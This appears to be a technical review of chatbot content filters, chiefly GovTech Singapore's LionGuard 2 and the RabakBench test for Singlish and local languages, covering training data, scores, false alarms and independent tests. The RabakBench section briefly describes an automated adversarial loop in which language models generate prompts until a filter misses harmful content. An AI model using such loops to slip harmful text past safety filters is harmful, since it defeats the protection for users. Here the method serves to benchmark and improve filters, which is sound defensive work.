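Models still struggle to apply long policies. The best model in *SafePyramid* (2026), GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2 per cent on the benchmark's main measure. One guard model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, scored 52.4 per cent when it received one rule at a time, up from 23.6 per cent. An off-topic check is often a single rule, so it should be easier to apply, though adding exceptions could make it harder.

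### Choosing between them

An LLM judge makes sense for a team that is about to launch, expects modest traffic and can send its users' messages to a model provider. It needs only a description of the scope, it can read the whole conversation, and the team can correct it by editing the description. GPT-4o mini's results suggest that false alarms are the main risk, so it would be sensible to log the judge's verdicts for a while before letting it block any messages.

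A small classifier is better for heavy traffic, or if messages have to stay on the team's own servers. It also returns a score, which the team can use to decide whether to log, warn or block. The bi-encoder is probably the safer of GovTech's two classifiers to start with, despite its lower F1 in the main test, because it did better on the outside collections of harmful prompts and accepts longer system prompts.

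Either way, the team should first test the filter on a few hundred messages written by people, including many near misses like the medicine question. After launch, the judge can label real messages, and once staff have corrected the labels, the team can use them to train its own classifier.

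## Building a content filter for Singapore's languages

A content filter in Singapore has to handle a good deal of Singlish as well as catch abuse such as "Your subsidy scheme is garbage and so are you". Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo of GovTech, who created the first LionGuard, quote a forum comment about "lao uncles who are drinking there for a few hours liao", where "lao" means old and "liao" means already. The comment, a harmless remark about people out late, also contains "chionging", a Chinese word for rushing with an English ending. Few of these words appear in standard English, so a filter trained on it can't easily distinguish a remark like this from an abusive one.

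General filters also raise false alarms. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the RabakBench test set, gives the example of "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro). The annotators recognised the phrase as a common way to express frustration, but most filters treated it as serious self-harm. A healthcare chatbot probably shouldn't ignore the phrase altogether, but offering a helpline number may be better than blocking the message.

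For the first LionGuard, Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from the HardwareZone forum and Singapore groups on Reddit, and had three language models label 138,000 of them. Half of these came from threads likely to contain abuse, but only about 6 per cent were labelled unsafe, and only 82 were labelled as self-harm. A small classifier trained on embeddings of the comments was 14 per cent better than widely used filters at separating safe from unsafe Singlish texts. LionGuard 2 uses the same basic design.

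### How LionGuard 2 works

Tan and colleagues sort harmful text into six categories, four of which have two levels of severity. A text can belong to several categories or none.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Unsuitable for all ages |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Self-harming action or suicide |
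| Other misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | No levels |
| Physical violence | No levels | No levels |

LionGuard 2's definitions follow Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Text counts as hateful only if it targets one of eight protected traits, such as race, religion, age or disability. Sexuality isn't one of them, so the labelling instructions class abuse about it as an insult. An organisation that uses different definitions would have to relabel the data. None of the categories covers bad medical advice, so LionGuard 2 isn't suitable for stopping a chatbot from telling someone to stop taking a medicine.

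The training set has 26,207 texts. Most of them (20,333) are comments from the same local forums, and 3,776 come from public English datasets. The other 2,098 are local comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as requests to a chatbot, because people write differently to chatbots than they do on forums. In the team's example, "your advice is garbage" becomes "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?"

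Language models also did the labelling. To choose them, the team had six people and six models label the same 50 texts. The team then compared each model with each person in turn, checking whether the model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best and labelled all the training texts. Tan and colleagues discarded any text on which the three disagreed, which worked better than a majority vote. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the borderline texts that are hardest for a filter to classify.

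The team left the OpenAI embedding model unchanged and trained only the classifier that takes its embeddings as input. The classifier has 0.85 million parameters and is 3.2 megabytes in size. It gives one overall "unsafe" score and a separate score for each category.

For a category with two levels, the classifier gives the probability *p*₁ that a text reaches at least level 1 and the probability *p*₂ that it reaches level 2. For hatefulness, level 1 is discriminatory text and level 2 is hate speech. Hate speech also counts as discriminatory, so *p*₂ can't be higher than *p*₁. If a comment gets *p*₁ = 0.70 and *p*₂ = 0.25, there is a 30 per cent chance that it isn't hateful, a 45 per cent chance that it is discriminatory but not hate speech, and a 25 per cent chance that it is hate speech. Scores of 0.40 and 0.60 would give level 1 alone an impossible probability of minus 20 per cent.

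An application could use the two scores to warn the user when *p*₁ is above 0.5 and block the message only when *p*₂ is also above 0.5. The formula in the paper applies a separate sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) to each output, which doesn't by itself prevent *p*₂ from being higher than *p*₁. Developers who rely on the levels should check for such cases.

### What drove the results

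Local data made the biggest difference. Among classifiers of the same design, one trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, one trained only on public English data scored 45.3, and one trained on both scored 81.5. The gap may be partly due to the amount of data, since the final training set has more than five times as many local comments as public English texts. Most of the benchmarks were also Singaporean.

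English data seems to matter more for Tamil. On RabakBench's Tamil texts, a classifier scored 50.9 when trained on Singlish alone and about 66.5 when trained on the final mix of Singlish and English. The team also tried translating the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil with GPT-4o mini. Adding the translations to the Singlish data cut the Tamil score to 23.1, and training on the Tamil translations alone gave 21.2. Tan and colleagues suspect GPT-4o mini toned down the abuse or got the context wrong.

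The final training set therefore has almost no text wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. LionGuard 2 can handle these languages only because the embedding model represents similar meanings similarly across languages. When the team replaced OpenAI's embedding model with each of five others, the Singlish score on RabakBench fell from 88.1 to between 44.6 and 64.2.

Tan and colleagues write that OpenAI's model had the highest F1, but in their table a small Qwen3 model scores 87.2 on the internal test set and OpenAI's scores 77.0. The Qwen3 model's Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores are also identical to a Cohere model's, so at least one of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

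Before choosing this design, the team ran a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences. They compared a classifier that used OpenAI embeddings with LlamaGuard-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter filter, which they fine-tuned on the same data.

| Pilot model | Internal test F1 | RabakBench Singlish F1 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on OpenAI embeddings | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds on a CPU |
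| Fine-tuned LlamaGuard-3-8B | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on an A100 GPU |

The small classifier scored 4 points lower on RabakBench, but its training was 960 times faster and needed no graphics processor. That makes it a good choice for a team that wants to retrain often as slang changes. The 60-second training time probably excludes computing the embeddings. At the speed the team reports for embedding texts one after another, 31,000 sentences of 20 tokens would take about 41 minutes. The paper's description of this as a small model beating a large one is also a little generous, because the classifier can't work without OpenAI's much larger embedding model.

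### RabakBench

Many of these scores come from RabakBench, which Chua and colleagues built at about the same time. "Rabak" is a local word for extreme. They started with comments from local forums and turned some into chatbot requests. They then attacked five filters to find harder examples. One language model wrote Singlish prompts and another analyzed the filter's mistakes, and the process repeated until the filter missed something harmful or flagged something harmless. A person removed prompts that made no sense or didn't sound local.

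This produced 1,341 Singlish texts. The three models that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled these, this time by majority vote. Their agreement with the human panel, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, bringing the total to 5,364. It had failed at a similar job for LionGuard 2's training data, but this time it had up to 20 examples per language, which language professionals had chosen or written over three rounds. Reviewers rated the Chinese and Malay translations within 0.2 points of human-checked ones on a five-point scale.

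Chua and colleagues ran 13 filters on the result, not including LionGuard 2. Average F1 ranged from 21.5 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails to 82.3 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Some filters scored much lower outside English. WildGuard, for instance, scored 78.9 on Singlish but 2.3 on Tamil. Its average of 47.3 is far below the 86.1 its developers reported on English tests, but most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil rather than Singlish.

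F1 is a poor guide to false alarms on this test. About 77 per cent of the texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 filters. LionGuard 2's Singlish score of 88.1 could mean that it catches 79 per cent of unsafe texts with no false alarms, or that it catches all of them and wrongly flags 88 per cent of the safe ones. Its actual performance is presumably somewhere in between, but Tan and colleagues don't give precision and recall separately.

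### Wins and losses against commercial filters

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six outside filters, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. These are some of the F1 scores on RabakBench:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
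| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |

The paper's main results table has the Chinese and Malay headings swapped, and the table above corrects them. Chua and colleagues give LlamaGuard 4 a score of 54.2 for Chinese and 65.9 for Malay, which shows the correct order. That order also fits the 88 per cent for Chinese and 78 per cent for Malay in Thian's report of Chua's remarks.

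LionGuard 2 leads clearly in Singlish and Chinese and more narrowly in Malay. In Tamil it scores below Google's filter, LlamaGuard 4 and its predecessor. On OpenAI's public moderation test set, which is in English, it scored 70.5, behind all six outside filters, including OpenAI's own (77.1) and LlamaGuard 3 (82.2). It caught every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests, but that set contains only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

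According to Thian, Chua told GovInsider that LionGuard 2 matched or outperformed 16 other systems. The paper has six outside systems and 16 public benchmarks, so the two numbers seem to have been mixed up. Chua also cited a jump in F1 from 58.4 to 87 per cent. Both scores are for RabakBench's Singlish texts, which include examples the team chose because existing filters got them wrong. The team used five filters to find these examples: the first LionGuard, OpenAI Moderation, Azure, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and LlamaGuard 3. It did not use LionGuard 2 in this way.

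LionGuard 2 also has an advantage because one team made both the filter and the test. Both use the same categories and the same three labelling models, so LionGuard 2 was trained to imitate the models whose votes determine the right answers. A filter built on a different but reasonable definition of an insult loses points. The team published the data, so anyone can relabel it or run other filters on it.

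A smaller test by the same team avoids some of these problems. Native speakers wrote and labelled 391 test cases, including harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words.

| Language | LionGuard 2 F1 | Best rival F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 85.0 | 82.6 (Azure) |
| Malay | 81.4 | 73.1 (Azure) |
| Tamil | 41.1 | 62.9 (Google) |
| All three | 72.7 | 74.2 (Azure) |

LionGuard 2's lead in Chinese shrank from 18 points on RabakBench to about 2, although its lead in Malay grew. It judged only 41 per cent of the Tamil cases correctly, while flagging every case as unsafe would have been right 67 per cent of the time. A chatbot with many Tamil-speaking users needs another filter for them.

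### Independent tests

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), who work outside GovTech at AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC, tested LionGuard 2 in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. The benchmark covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers wrote or checked the texts. LionGuard 2 had the lowest average score of any filter tested at judging chatbots' replies, but GovTech didn't build it for Thai, Burmese or most of the other languages.

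The results for users' prompts in English, Malay and Tamil are a fairer test. Each cell in the table below gives LionGuard 2's result and then OpenAI Moderation's. The "ranking" score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all thresholds, while F1 depends on the threshold in use.

| Prompts | F1 | Ranking | Harmless prompts flagged |
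|---|---|---|---|
| General, English | 81.1 / 68.1 | 85.6 / 88.0 | 46.2% / 5.2% |
| General, Malay | 76.8 / 50.7 | 78.6 / 83.9 | 45.0% / 5.2% |
| General, Tamil | 50.3 / 21.4 | 64.0 / 71.3 | 37.8% / 0.8% |
| About Singapore, English | 88.6 / 66.2 | 96.7 / 97.7 | 4.8% / 0.0% |
| About Singapore, Tamil | 44.4 / 3.7 | 56.7 / 80.4 | 23.3% / 0.0% |

In every row, LionGuard 2 has the better F1 but OpenAI's filter has the better ranking. OpenAI's filter misses many harmful prompts at its usual threshold but rarely flags harmless ones, so a lower threshold would probably close much of the F1 gap. Tasawong and colleagues similarly found that LlamaGuard 3's F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. Some of LionGuard 2's lead in GovTech's own comparison may therefore come from testing every filter at 0.5. A team with a few hundred labelled messages could tune its current filter's threshold before switching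 to another filter.

LionGuard 2 raises a worrying number of false alarms. It flagged about 116 of the 251 harmless general prompts in English. Those prompts come from existing safety tests, some of which include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users should trigger false alarms less often. On the more clear-cut prompts about Singapore, it flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless ones and caught about 83 per cent of the harmful ones. If a chatbot received 10,000 messages like these, 100 of them harmful, LionGuard 2 would catch about 83 and wrongly flag about 475.

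This test includes neither Singlish nor Chinese, LionGuard 2's best languages, so it can't confirm or refute GovTech's main claim. It also counts harms that LionGuard 2 doesn't cover, such as privacy breaches and specialised advice. This lowers the share of harmful prompts LionGuard 2 catches but doesn't explain its false alarms.

Tasawong and colleagues also criticise RabakBench for relying on forum posts, which people mostly write to each other rather than to a chatbot. For teams that need Thai or Vietnamese, *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes newer filters for the region that can check images as well as text.

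### Running LionGuard 2

LionGuard 2 sends every text to OpenAI for embedding before scoring it, so a personal-data filter has to run first. This is true even if a team downloads the classifier and runs the chatbot's model on its own servers. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the embedding model, GovTech will have to retrain and retest the classifier, and the open embedding models it tried did much worse on Singlish. GovTech's public demonstration logs what people type, after anonymising it, so it is unsuitable for testing real users' messages.

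Tan and colleagues report speeds of about 250 tokens a second for the embedding step, 15,000 for the classifier and 300 for the two together. The last figure can't be right if the steps run one after the other, because the whole process can't be faster than its slowest step. The combined speed would be about 246 tokens a second, or roughly 0.4 seconds for a 100-token message. Processing texts in batches or storing embeddings for reuse would increase that speed.

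The overall score sometimes flags a text that no category score does. This happened with 4.2 per cent of about 43,000 test texts, and with 10 per cent of RabakBench's Singlish texts. An application that blocked one of these texts would be unable to tell the user why.

In another 0.7 per cent, a category score was above the threshold but the overall score wasn't. An application that checks only the overall score would let these texts through, about 300 in Tan and colleagues' tests, although they write that the mismatch lets no harmful text through. Flagging a text when either score is above the threshold would catch them. The category scores are less accurate than the overall score, though. For violence on RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 40.0, against 57.7 for OpenAI's filter.

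GovTech has since released LionGuard 2.1 and LionGuard 2-lite, both last updated in November 2025 according to its model list. Version 2.1 has 849,000 parameters, the same as LionGuard 2, and 2-lite has 259,000. If the classifier's first layer has 256 units, cutting the embeddings from 3,072 numbers to 768 would explain the difference, so 2-lite probably uses a smaller embedding model. If a team can run that model itself, 2-lite would let it keep its users' messages on its own servers. LionGuard 2's test results don't carry over to either version, so the team would need to test the new versions, preferably on its own users' Singlish.
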